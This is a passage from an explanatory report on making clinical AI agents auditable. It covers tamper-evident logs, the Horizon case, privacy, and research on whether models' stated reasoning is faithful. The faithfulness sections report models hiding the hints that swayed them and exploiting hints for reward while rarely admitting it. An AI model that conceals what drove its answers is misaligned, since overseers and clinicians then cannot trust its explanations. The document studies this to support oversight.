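FHIR's Provenance resource draws on PROV, a general model that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. PROV describes a history in terms of entities (such as a laboratory result or an order), activities (such as proposing a renewal) and agents (people, organisations or software). In the renewal case, the activity "propose renewal" used the entity "potassium result, version 1", and the software agent acted on behalf of the clinic. PROV suits histories that span health software and other systems, such as a model developer's training records.

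Neither standard guarantees a usable record. FHIR makes most of these elements optional, so an AuditEvent can be valid without identifying which result the agent read. The clinic has to write its own list of required fields into the contract with its software supplier.

### How far current agents fall short

Little direct evidence exists on how many agents keep records of this quality. Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source projects (OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct) with a scanner that reads program code without running it and looks for known kinds of security weakness. It reported 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the language model without checking it.

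The argument is that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. An attacker who can use unchecked input to run commands, for instance, may also be able to edit the log. That is plausible, but the scan did not measure whether any of the projects could reconstruct an action, and Nian and colleagues say that the findings are not direct measures of auditability. The number of security flaws in a project does not show whether it keeps a detailed log.

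The count should also be read with caution, because the scanner placed only 134 of the 617 findings in its highest confidence tier. When the team ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms. Most of the dismissed findings reflected OpenClaw's deliberate trust in its plug-ins, so the same rate need not apply to the six projects. The team also built the scanner, and several of the projects are research software that no hospital would install. The scan is a reason to question suppliers closely, but it does not estimate how many clinical agents would fail an audit.

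Only two of the tools and frameworks in their review of published approaches offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected record. The review covered designs and papers, so it may have missed unpublished protections in commercial health software.

### How a hash chain works

A tamper-evident log makes later alteration detectable. It is usually built with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any data into a short code of fixed length. The same data always gives the same code, changing one character gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data that share a code.

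A hash chain includes the previous entry's code in the calculation of each new one. In symbols, h(i) = H(event(i), h(i−1)), where H is the hash function. The open-source library that Ojewale and colleagues wrote uses a standard function called SHA-256 and starts the chain with the fixed word "GENESIS". Suppose that a renewal goes wrong because a clinician approves it despite a high potassium result. With short invented codes in place of the real ones, the log looks like this:

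1. Event 1 is "agent read potassium result, 5.9". The software calculates h(1) = H(event 1, GENESIS) and stores the answer, 7c1e.
2. Event 2 is "clinician approved proposal". The software calculates h(2) = H(event 2, 7c1e) and stores a940.
3. Event 3 is "order sent to pharmacy". The software calculates h(3) = H(event 3, a940) and stores 52fb.

Suppose someone changes 5.9 to 4.4 in the first entry after the patient comes to harm. An auditor who recalculates h(1) from the altered text gets e03d, which does not match the stored 7c1e. The person could replace 7c1e with e03d to make the first entry pass, but the second entry would then fail because its code depended on 7c1e. To hide the change, the person would have to recalculate every later code in the log.

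The clinic that owns the log could easily rewrite all of it, because the hash function is public and an ordinary computer can recalculate a long chain quickly. Every code in the new chain would still match. The auditor would notice only if she had kept a copy of an old code, such as 52fb, because the rewritten chain would end in a different one.

Cutting entries off the end is even easier. If someone deletes event 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues say that an auditor who replays the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but the auditor can rule out truncation only by knowing from another source what the latest code should be.

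A chain also can't reveal an event that the software never logged, because the omission breaks no link. Nor can it detect an entry that was wrong when it was logged. If the agent misread a result of 5.9 in the chart as 4.4 and logged that, the entry would still pass every check.

The clinic can address both problems by comparing the agent's log with records that others made independently. The pharmacy has its own list of orders from the clinic, and the laboratory has its own copy of the result. If the pharmacy received 301 renewals over a weekend and the agent's log contains 300, the clinic knows that an entry is missing, even though the log's chain is intact.

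### Signatures, anchors and separate custody

Nian and colleagues place append-only logs at level 1 of their integrity scale, hash chains at level 2 and digital signatures at level 3. The signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, so an outsider can verify who signed a record without trusting the system that stored it. Signing an old log does not show whether it was changed before it was signed.

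The scale does not account for who holds the signing key. A clinic that signs its own log can rewrite the chain and sign it again, and the log will still reach level 3. Signatures offer more protection when different people sign different entries, as Ojewale and colleagues suggest for logs with several writers. If the clinician signs her approval with a key that the log's administrator cannot use, the administrator cannot forge an approval, although deleting one is still possible.

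Outside anchoring makes it possible to detect a rewritten chain. At regular intervals, the clinic sends its latest hash code to a party it does not control, such as a timestamping service. The code reveals nothing useful about the patients, but changing any earlier entry in the chain would produce a different code. If the clinic sends the code every midnight, someone could still rewrite the current day's entries undetected, so the interval should match how quickly someone might want to cover up a mistake.

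Crosby and Wallach (2009) give the most thorough treatment of an untrustworthy log owner in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. They assume that the organisation running the log may cheat at any time, including when it signs. Each time it adds an event, it must issue a signed code, called a commitment, that covers the whole log so far. Whoever sent the event passes the commitment on to auditors. An auditor can then demand proof that a particular event is still in the log, or that an earlier and a later commitment match on the events they both cover.

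The second kind of proof is necessary because an owner could keep two versions of the log. A clinic might show its insurer a history in which a clinician approved every order and show the medical board another in which she did not. Each version would pass an internal check. Crosby and Wallach detect this by having auditors exchange the commitments they receive or having the owner publish each one.

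They also insist that a tamper-evident log needs regular auditing. If the log's owner knows that nobody will check a certain commitment, it can change the events behind that commitment without risk of detection. At least one auditor has to be honest, and the people or programs that submit events have to do so correctly. A hospital that never audits its "tamper-proof" log gets very little protection from it.

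Checking a simple chain requires more data as it grows, because the auditor needs every entry between two points. Proving that one randomly chosen event is in a log of 80 million might take 800 MB of data. Crosby and Wallach's alternative hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and so on until a single code covers the whole log. A proof needs only the codes along one path through this tree, which came to about 3 KB in their prototype. The prototype could add 1,750 signed events per second on one processor core of that period. A small clinic could recheck its whole chain every night, but a supplier that logs for hundreds of hospitals would benefit from the tree.

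Organisations can also protect a log by having someone other than the AI system's operator keep it. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that, where several organisations contribute to one AI system, a neutral party could run the shared log. This costs money and means that one more party holds sensitive data. A clinic can get part of the benefit by separating duties, as businesses already do in purchasing, so that whoever administers the agent cannot also administer its log.

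### The Horizon case

The UK Post Office's Horizon system is a well-known example of the harm that can result when people trust records that others could change. From 1999, branches kept their accounts on Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied. When the system showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. It prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting, and many went to prison or lost their livelihoods.

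In December 2019, in the *Horizon Issues* judgment in *Bates v Post Office*, the High Court in London found that Fujitsu staff could remotely insert, edit and delete branch transaction data without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office had for years said this was impossible. The court also found that faults in the Horizon software had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute.

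A hash chain with outside anchors would have helped with only part of this, by exposing edits to old transactions. It would not have flagged a transaction that support staff inserted, since that would have been a valid new entry. To reveal those insertions, Horizon needed to give each member of support staff a separate identity and show it to the subpostmaster. The chain would also not have caught the software faults, because it would have recorded the false shortfalls like any other entry.

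English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Such evidence was hard for the subpostmasters to produce because the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the detailed data. In many of the cases that reached the Court of Appeal, the Post Office had prosecuted without obtaining the audit data that could have tested its claim.

Horizon was conventional accounting software, but a clinic that uses a renewal agent may depend on its supplier in the same way. If the log shows that a clinician approved a dangerous order and she denies it, she needs to know who else could write to the log, including the supplier's support engineers. She also needs access to the record of what they did. The clinic should secure that access in its contract, because the supplier may be a party to the dispute after an injury.

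### What a complete log does to privacy

A full record of an agent's work can become a second copy of the patient's chart. To renew lisinopril, the agent might read pages of notes that include a psychiatric diagnosis or an HIV test, and a log that saves every input will save those too. The people who maintain the log may include some whom the clinic would not allow to read the chart. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a given purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. Nian and colleagues concede that comprehensive audit records can conflict with such rules, but they do not work out how to reconcile the two.

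The simplest measure is to store references instead of copies. The log can record that the agent read version 1 of a specific potassium result, while the value stays in the chart behind the usual access controls. For the approval screen, the clinic can save the layout's version and references to the values it displayed, then rebuild the screen on request. This works only if the chart keeps its old versions and the software can still display the old layout, so the clinic should test it.

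Ojewale and colleagues also suggest logging hashes and redacted summaries of sensitive content and keeping the full text in a more restricted store. But a plain hash can reveal a short value. A potassium result between 2.0 and 9.0, to one decimal place, has only 71 possible values, so anyone could hash all of them and look for the match. The software should append a long random number to each value before hashing it and keep that number in the restricted store.

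Some audits need sensitive data. Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, tested whether a decision log could reveal bias. They created 1,000 artificial patient records, built in a difference between men and women, and trained two models to predict readmission to hospital within 30 days. The audit found that the share of readmitted patients one model correctly identified differed by about 26 percentage points between the sexes. For the other model, the gap was about 5 points and could have been chance. The researchers knew the bias was there because they had planted it, and real hospital records are much messier. Any audit for this kind of bias requires access to each patient's sex. A clinic can let an authorised auditor link the log to patients' charts instead of recording sex in every log entry.

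Access to the log also needs limits. Ojewale and colleagues want every export of audit data to create a log entry, so that the organisation can see who looked at what. They also warn against using logs to justify surveillance of workers. This warning applies particularly to approval records, which can show how many seconds each clinician spent on each case. Those times are valuable for judging whether approval works as a safeguard, but a manager could also use them to push slow, careful clinicians to speed up.

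### Keeping, deleting and sharing records

The AI Act sets a minimum retention period of six months. HIPAA requires organisations to keep the documentation it mandates for six years, but doesn't make clear whether this includes raw activity logs. Organisations can sensibly keep small fields, such as identifiers, versions, approvals and hashes, for as long as someone could bring a claim, and delete bulky copies of the agent's inputs much sooner.

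Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, just as tampering would. The clinic can avoid this by storing the sensitive content outside the chain and putting only its hash inside. It can then delete the content, along with the random number hashed with it, and the chain will still pass its checks.

Crosby and Wallach go further by letting the owner prove that it deleted only what it was allowed to. Their software marks each event that the organisation must keep and carries the mark up through the tree to every code that covers the event. If a branch has no mark at the top, it contains no protected event, so the owner can delete the branch and show an auditor the unmarked code. In a trial with four million events from university servers, keeping only the events from a single machine removed about 98% of the events and 95% of the tree.

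In medicine, a drawback of this method is that the organisation has to decide which attributes to mark when it creates the log, but may not learn that a renewal matters until a complaint arrives a year later. After deleting part of the log, it also can't use that part's commitments in later proofs, so any audit that depends on them has to happen before the deletion.

Records are also harder to use when several companies hold them separately. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical health system that uses an AI assistant to draft visit notes. Its patient safety office notices late follow-up of abnormal test results for several patients, many of whose notes the assistant drafted. To investigate, the office needs to know which version and instructions the assistant was using at each visit, information the supplier may hold. It also needs to know how often clinicians accepted the draft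 unchanged, which is in the hospital's own records.

Their solution is for the supplier to give the hospital, for each relevant event, a signed pointer to the entry in the supplier's log, with a few harmless fields such as the model's version and a hash of the entry. The hospital can later check that the entry it receives is the one the supplier originally logged. The supplier doesn't have to hand over its whole log or reveal trade secrets, and the hospital doesn't have to send the supplier more patient data.

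Ojewale and colleagues built a small working library, but it covers only part of this design, and they leave trials with real auditors and organisations to future research. Nian and colleagues list reaching a joint verdict from several partial records as an unsolved problem. Investigators can sometimes recover part of a missing record from surviving text, but not a field that nobody captured. A signed pointer also doesn't oblige the supplier to keep the entry. If the supplier deletes its logs after six months and the patient complains after a year, the hospital will have a valid signature on a reference to an entry that no longer exists.

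## Recording why a decision was made

Even a complete, unaltered log of the lisinopril renewal may not explain why it happened. The log shows that the agent read a potassium result of 4.4 mmol/L and proposed another 90 days of tablets, and that a clinician approved. Someone who asks why might want to know what caused the proposal, what justified it, or why the clinician approved it.

The cause is whatever in the model's input led it to propose renewal. That may have been the potassium result. But if the chart also holds a note from last year that reads "stable, continue lisinopril", the model might have proposed renewal because of the note, whatever the potassium level.

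The justification is the evidence and the rule that make renewal a sound decision. Here the evidence is the potassium result, its date and the unchanged dose. The rule is the clinic's protocol, which in this example allows renewal if the latest potassium result is less than a year old and no higher than 5.0 mmol/L. Whether this justification holds does not depend on what happened inside the model.

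The clinician has her own reason for approving the agent's proposal. She may have checked the potassium, remembered the patient from a recent visit, or approved it because the agent's last fifty proposals had been fine.

The cause, the justification and the clinician's reason can differ without anyone noticing. If last year's note caused the proposal, this renewal is still justified because the potassium is normal, but the agent will also propose renewal for the next patient with a similar note and a high potassium of 5.9. A medical board mostly needs the justification and the clinician's reason. The justification would also supply much of any explanation the law requires the clinic to give the patient. Engineers need the cause to prevent the next error.

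The justification is the easiest to record. The decision record already refers to the exact result, so the clinic only has to add the version of the protocol and have ordinary software confirm that the result meets it. The clinician has to give her reason when she approves, because by the time of a complaint she will be relying on memory and will know how the case turned out. The clinic could ask her to tick what she checked and to write a sentence only when she changes or rejects a proposal, since clinicians would soon just type "OK" if every routine renewal required a written reason.

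*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model's stated reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused its answer, so recording that reasoning doesn't establish the cause. To find the cause, someone has to change something and see whether the answer changes.

### The model's own explanation

Many language models generate a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that comes before the answer. A clinic can store this text at little cost. However, the text is another output of the model and need not describe the calculation that produced the answer, even though it looks like a record of the cause. Researchers call stated reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what influenced the answer.

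Training doesn't reliably make reasoning faithful, since a model can earn a reward for a correct answer whatever reasons it gives. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites experiments in which training on correct answers alone lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes early tests from 2023, in which Lanham and colleagues altered a model's written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes, rewording it or replacing it with filler. If the answer stayed the same after they inserted a mistake, the model had probably not relied on that reasoning. The results varied a good deal between models and tasks.

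Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' reasoning mentioned hints that had influenced their answers. Young (2026) describes the design and main results in *Lie to Me*. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with one of six kinds of hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion or an answer key in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Unfaithful explanations were longer than faithful ones, so detail was not a sign of accuracy. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

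These were reasoning models, which developers train to produce long chains of thought. Older models did worse on a similar test. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for the DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

### Newer tests of stated reasoning

In 2026, Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 10,276 cases, a model changed its answer to match a hint. The worst model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 39.7% of its cases and the best in 89.9%, and model size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed, and that his judge may have used a broader definition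 of acknowledgement.

Measured faithfulness depends heavily on the choice of judge. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall faithfulness rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The strictest method checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while the others gave more credit for mentioning it. For hints that quoted a professor, one method rated 97% of the reasoning faithful and another 54%. One model ranked first under one method and seventh under another. A hospital should therefore not choose between suppliers by comparing faithfulness scores from different studies.

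A cruder word search in *Lie to Me* found that the models' reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but their final answers did so in only about 28.6%. A clinic that saves only the explanation the clinician saw may therefore lose most of these mentions.

Agents raise a further difficulty because they get most of their information through tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models the same cue about a person's preferences, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. When an answer followed the cue, the model's reasoning was less likely to record the decision to follow it if the cue had come through the tool. This was true of every model, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. Models also recorded the decision less often when the cue came in raw material, such as a chain of emails,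 than when it came in a plain summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them record the decision more often.

The cues concerned topics such as politics and ethics, and the researchers had scripted the tool call, so the percentages don't apply to a prescribing agent. But a renewal agent also reads the old note "continue lisinopril" as raw text from a tool.

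*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. When the prompt included a wrong hint, the models chose the hinted answer 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. This disclosure did not make Claude safer, because it followed the wrong hints about as often as the others.

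Stated reasoning is still worth keeping. Young cites researchers who argue that it can help people monitor a model even when it doesn't accurately describe the computation. If the agent's reasoning mentions last year's note, the clinic has good reason to investigate whether the note influenced the decision. The note could still have influenced it even if the reasoning mentions only the potassium.

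### Answers that cite their sources

Because the cause is so hard to establish, some designers concentrate on the justification. Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, propose a system in which every claim carries a reference that the clinician can open. Their example is a patient with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection:

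1. The clinician asks what fluids to give a patient with suspected sepsis and low blood pressure. The software fetches the patient's vital signs and converts "low blood pressure" into the standard medical term, hypotension.
2. A search program looks through a curated library of guidelines and studies, each labelled with its origin, date and strength of evidence. It retrieves a passage from an international sepsis guideline.
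3. A language model writes an answer from the retrieved text and attaches a reference to each claim. It recommends 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight, and shows that the guideline's recommendation is strong but the evidence behind it is of low quality.
4. A second AI agent checks that the cited text supports the answer before the clinician sees it.
5. In the background, the system logs the question, hashes of the patient data, the identifiers of the retrieved documents, the reasoning steps and the answer.

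Alu and Oluwadare have not built or tested this system, and the sepsis case is only a walkthrough. They plan to start with simulations that measure how well the citations support the answers. A later study of 50 to 60 clinicians would compare the system with an ordinary AI assistant that cites sources and with no AI.

The paper says an auditor could "replay" the log to see exactly how the AI combined the facts. The log would show which passages the search retrieved, but if the model writes the reasoning steps, they are no better evidence of what caused the decision than any other chain of thought. The paper also claims that the design guarantees support for every assertion, but then concedes that systems of this kind can attach the wrong citation.

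*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the intended use. For example, a real guideline might support the claim that a yearly potassium test is enough for most people on lisinopril, but still be the wrong source for a patient with kidney disease who needs testing more often.

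Many AI citations point to real sources that don't fully support the claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,649 citations that three models had given for biomedical claims, all to sources that existed. Only 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% were to the wrong paper. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results for medical questions. An automated checker judged that the cited page supported 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements it could assess. Automated checkers make mistakes, and neither test used a curated clinical library, where results might be better. Still, clinicians shouldn't assume that a working link leads to a page that supports the advice.

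A model can produce a claim from what it learned in training and then cite a passage on the same topic. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss that examined the internals of a model that had a search function. They found that the decision to add a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

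Reviewers need to find out why an answer lacks support, because the remedy depends on the cause. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) tested an agent that used cancer patients' records to answer questions, and reviewers sorted its unsupported answers by cause. The agent might have retrieved the right document and misread it, the search might have missed the document, or the record might never have contained the information. A better search tool would help only in the second case.

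Designers can also require the model to quote its source word for word, so that ordinary software can check whether the quotation is genuine. This works only if the model complies. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), three small models left more than 40% of their clinical claims without an exact quotation, though the larger models did much better. A quotation can also be exact but irrelevant to the claim.

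The lisinopril renewal is easier to check than most medical questions. Its main claims are that the potassium was 4.4 on a certain date and that the protocol's limit is 5.0. A short program can check the first against the chart and the second against the protocol, and hold the proposal if either is wrong.

### Running the decision again

An investigator can rerun a decision only if the clinic has kept the exact model version and settings, the full prompt with its standing instructions, the retrieved documents as they were that day, and the results of every tool call. *FastOMOP* (Moeller-Grell, Shenzhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system for querying hospital data that links the trace of each run to the exact prompt used. If a clinic logs only the name "renewal prompt" and edits that prompt every month, it can't later tell which wording the agent was given.

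Even with identical inputs, the second run may differ from the first. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable word, but the output can still vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a total can depend slightly on the order of addition, which can change with the other work the server is doing. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

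Hosted models add uncertainty. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study in neurocritical care, notes that commercial web interfaces hide some of the instructions and settings, and that vendors update their models rapidly. If the clinic repeats a prompt under the same model name, a different version of the model may answer it.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, measured repeatability on 150 medical exam questions. They asked six models each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, which allows a fair amount of randomness. On average, 73% to 96% of a model's runs agreed on the answer, depending on the model. When another model reworded the question without changing the clinical details, the models kept their original answer 49% to 90% of the time.

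The stated reasons varied much more than the answers. Lists of key clinical factors from two runs of the same model overlapped by only about 3% to 14% on average. Some of this variation may be different wording for the same finding, but an investigator who reruns a case and gets the same recommendation may still get a different explanation.

This is a small preprint on exam questions, and a renewal agent at a low temperature could be much more consistent, so the clinic should measure its own agent's consistency. It should also rerun a disputed case many times, because one rerun can't show whether an error is rare or regular. If the agent proposes the bad renewal in 3 of 100 runs, the original was probably a chance error, but if it does so in 97, every similar patient is at risk.

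Reruns become impossible once the vendor retires the model and withdraws access. The stored record still shows what the model received and produced, but nobody can test what would have happened with a different potassium result. A successor model is no substitute, because it may handle the same chart differently. The clinic can ask for advance notice in its contract and run its tests on open cases before the shutdown. It could also use an open-weight model and keep its own copy, along with the software that runs it, but it would have to maintain both.

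### Changing one fact

A counterfactual test is the most direct way for an outsider to investigate the cause. The clinic reruns the case with one fact changed and everything else the same. For the renewal, it might run the original chart 100 times with a potassium of 4.4 and 100 times with 5.9, then compare how often the agent proposes renewal:

effect = P(renewal proposed, potassium 4.4) − P(renewal proposed, potassium 5.9)

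Suppose the agent proposes renewal 97 times at 4.4 and 12 times at 5.9. The effect is 85 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so the potassium result clearly matters, though the 12 renewals at 5.9 are still a serious safety problem. If the counts are instead 97 and 95, the 2-point difference is well within the margin of error, and the clinic has good reason to think something else is driving the proposals, even if the agent gives potassium as its reason. The clinic can then remove last year's note and run the test again.

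The test has to change the fact everywhere it appears. If the chart also contains a comment that "potassium is normal", changing only the number creates a contradiction, and the agent may rely on the comment. The new value should also cross the limit in the protocol, because a change within the limit, such as from 4.4 to 4.8, should not affect the decision. The data should reach the model through the same tool as in normal use, since Gema and colleagues found that how the data arrives affects at least what the reasoning reveals.

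A large effect shows that this version of the agent responds to a change in potassium between these two values in this chart. It doesn't show how the model processed the number, or what happened in the original run if the version has changed since. It also doesn't show that the agent would respond at 5.3, or in a patient with a longer chart. The clinic can learn more by testing a range of values on many charts before launch and after every update.

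Tests that remove a fact are harder to interpret. Bolla and colleagues had each model list the key clinical concepts behind its answer. They then deleted these concepts from the question one at a time and asked it again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. In a similar test by Afolabi and colleagues, about 10% of the stated reasoning steps made a difference.

Bolla and colleagues take their low figure as a sign that the models often rely on shortcuts and add plausible reasons afterwards. That may be true, but several findings in a case often point to the same diagnosis, so a doctor who used all of them would also reach the same diagnosis without one of them. This could explain why correct answers were less sensitive to deletions than wrong ones (21% against 40%), and easy questions less than hard ones. Afolabi and colleagues accept that deleting one step at a time can't capture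 how steps work together.

Chance can also make a concept look important when it isn't. In Bolla and colleagues' worked example, three concepts counted as causes. One was DiGeorge syndrome, which was the model's own diagnosis, and another was a consequence of that syndrome. Neither appears in their summary of the case, so there may have been little or nothing to delete, and the answer may have changed only because the model ran again. Repeated runs with and without each concept would have helped to show whether the change was due to chance.

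### Fixed rules and simpler models

All this testing is necessary because nobody can read a language model's decision from its internal workings. For some steps, the clinic could avoid the problem by using a method that people can read. The protocol's potassium rule, for example, fits in a few lines of code. If that code makes the decision, the rule that justifies the renewal also caused it. The code always gives the same output for the same input, and the clinic can keep a copy of it for decades. Alu and Oluwadare similarly call older rule-based medical software "intrinsically auditable".

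A statistical model can also be simple enough to read, such as a score that adds points for age, kidney function and other drugs. A reviewer can work out the score by hand and see which item decided the result. With a complex model, the clinic has to rely on an explanation produced afterwards. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic systems in computational pathology* that such an explanation may not accurately represent the computation. Their review of AI agents that examine tissue images found that the agents are technically feasible but have no established clinical benefit, and that fixed specialist models remain preferable in some conditions. Those models are not necessarily easy to interpret, but they are easier to validate because they do a narrow task the same way each time.

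The strongest objection is that simple methods can perform worse. The potassium rule would renew lisinopril for a patient who had begun using a potassium-based salt substitute since the blood test. A language model might find the salt substitute in a nurse's note. Refusing to use the model because nobody can fully explain it would then expose that patient to avoidable harm. A clinic can only find out how much worse the simple method performs by running both methods on the same past cases.

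Fixed rules can still depend on judgements made outside them. Someone has to choose a potassium threshold of 5.0 instead of 5.5, and decide how old a result may be. If a language model extracts the potassium value from a scanned letter, the rule will use that value even if it is wrong. FastOMOP's fixed checks, for example, blocked all 20 hostile requests in a small test, but on ordinary questions, where a language model had to interpret the request and write the database query, the system's reliability scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.94 across three datasets.

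The person who sets the limit at 5.0 does so before any patient is affected, and can record their name, the date and the reason. A specialist who thinks the limit is too high can then challenge that person. Nobody can challenge a threshold in the same way when it is only implicit in a model's billions of parameters and may change with the next update.

For the renewal, the clinic can combine the two methods. The fixed rule determines whether the potassium result permits renewal, and the language model reads the notes for anything the rule would miss. If the model finds a mention of a salt substitute, it can hold the renewal and send the case to a clinician, but it can't approve a renewal the rule has refused. If the model misreads the notes, the outcome is either an unnecessary review or the result the rule alone would have given. The clinic still has to count the unnecessary reviews, because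 each one delays a renewal.

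## Controlling what an AI system may see and do

The clinic's potassium rule achieves little if the agent can send a renewal that the rule blocks by another route. Software outside the model therefore has to identify the program making a request and who allowed it to make such requests, and check that this one stays within the limits, before anything reaches the pharmacy.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that permission should be decided at each tool call, when an agent asks another system to read, change or send something. The usual alternative is to give the agent a broad login when it starts and trust it from then on. They want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, within what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards, but find that few documented deployments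 reliably achieve all three.

### Why an agent needs its own identity

An agent that works under a clinician's login confuses the activity log and also gets all of her permissions. It can open any chart in the clinic, sign orders and prescribe opioids, although it only needs to read one chart and draft one renewal. If the agent malfunctions, the clinic can cut it off only by disabling her login, perhaps while she is treating a patient.

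Borrowed logins can mislead other systems too. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that uses a physician's login on a telemedicine portal. The portal shows it the whole record, including a video assessment, as it would for a physician. The agent handles only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written notes and adds a standard caveat that it did not use all the information. The physician overlooks the caveat. If the portal had been able to identify the user as a text-only agent, it could have prompted a person to watch the video.

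Existing login standards make this mistake easy. OAuth 2.0, for example, lets a calendar service read someone's airline bookings using a token, a piece of data that proves the user gave permission, instead of the person's password. According to *AI Identity* (2026), organisations that apply OAuth to agents unchanged either let the agent reuse the user's token, which amounts to impersonation, or issue fixed keys with very broad access. Both practices remove the accountability that made OAuth valuable.

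A separate identity establishes that the renewal agent is making the request, but the clinic still has to decide what the agent may do.

### Delegating one task

Delegation lets a system act on behalf of a person or organisation within stated limits. South and colleagues extend OAuth with two new tokens so that delegation can be checked. The user already has a token that proves who they are. The first new token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations. The user signs the second, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how to revoke it. A health record system can check all of this before it responds to the agent.

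For the lisinopril renewal, the delegation might look like this:

| Part of the delegation | Content |
|---|---|
| Person | The clinician on duty for renewals |
| Agent | The renewal agent, with its version |
| Task | Prepare a response to request R-5521 |
| May read | This patient's current prescriptions, potassium and kidney results, and notes since the last blood test |
| May do | Draft one renewal at the existing dose, for up to 90 days |
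| May not do | Send an order, or pass the task to another agent |
| Expiry | After 30 minutes, or sooner if the clinician withdraws it |

Once the clinician approves proposal P-2, the clinic's software can issue a second grant that lets the agent send that order once. If she doesn't look at the proposal until the next morning, the first grant will have expired, but she can still approve the proposal because the permission to send starts only after she approves it.

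South and colleagues' design assumes that a human user knowingly grants the permission. A renewal agent that runs all night has no user present, so the clinic has to name a person whose standing permission the software can narrow for each request. The signature then proves only whose permission the agent used, because that person may never have known of the request.

Ordinary software must also be able to enforce the limits. An instruction such as "renew only for stable patients" leaves the agent to decide who is stable. South and colleagues consider natural-language limits useful for expressing what people want but too unreliable to use alone. They propose that a language model translate the instruction into structured rules, which a person reviews and corrects. "Stable" might become "same dose for six months, and potassium no higher than 5.0 in the past year". The reviewer has to understand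 medicine as well as software, because a precise rule can still select the wrong patients.

Permissions need particular care when one agent hands work to another. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that each handover can only reduce authority. An agent's effective permissions are then those that everyone in the chain holds:

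K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Here K₀ is the set of permissions held by the person who started the task, and the other sets belong to the agents along the chain. Suppose the clinician may read laboratory results, read notes, draft renewals and sign orders. The renewal agent may do all of these except sign orders, and a helper agent that looks up test results may only read laboratory results. Even if someone mistakenly configures the helper's login to sign orders, the helper still cannot sign them, because the renewal agent does not have that permission to pass on.

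*AI Identity* reports that no production-ready standard lets every system in such a chain trace the permission back to the original person. Until one exists, a clinic can avoid much of the problem by not letting its agent delegate.

### Limiting access before the agent reads

Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access it needs for its current task. With a language model, this limit has to apply before retrieval. Once a psychiatric note is in the model's input, it can influence the output and the model's provider may hold a copy, even if the note is deleted from the agent's answer.

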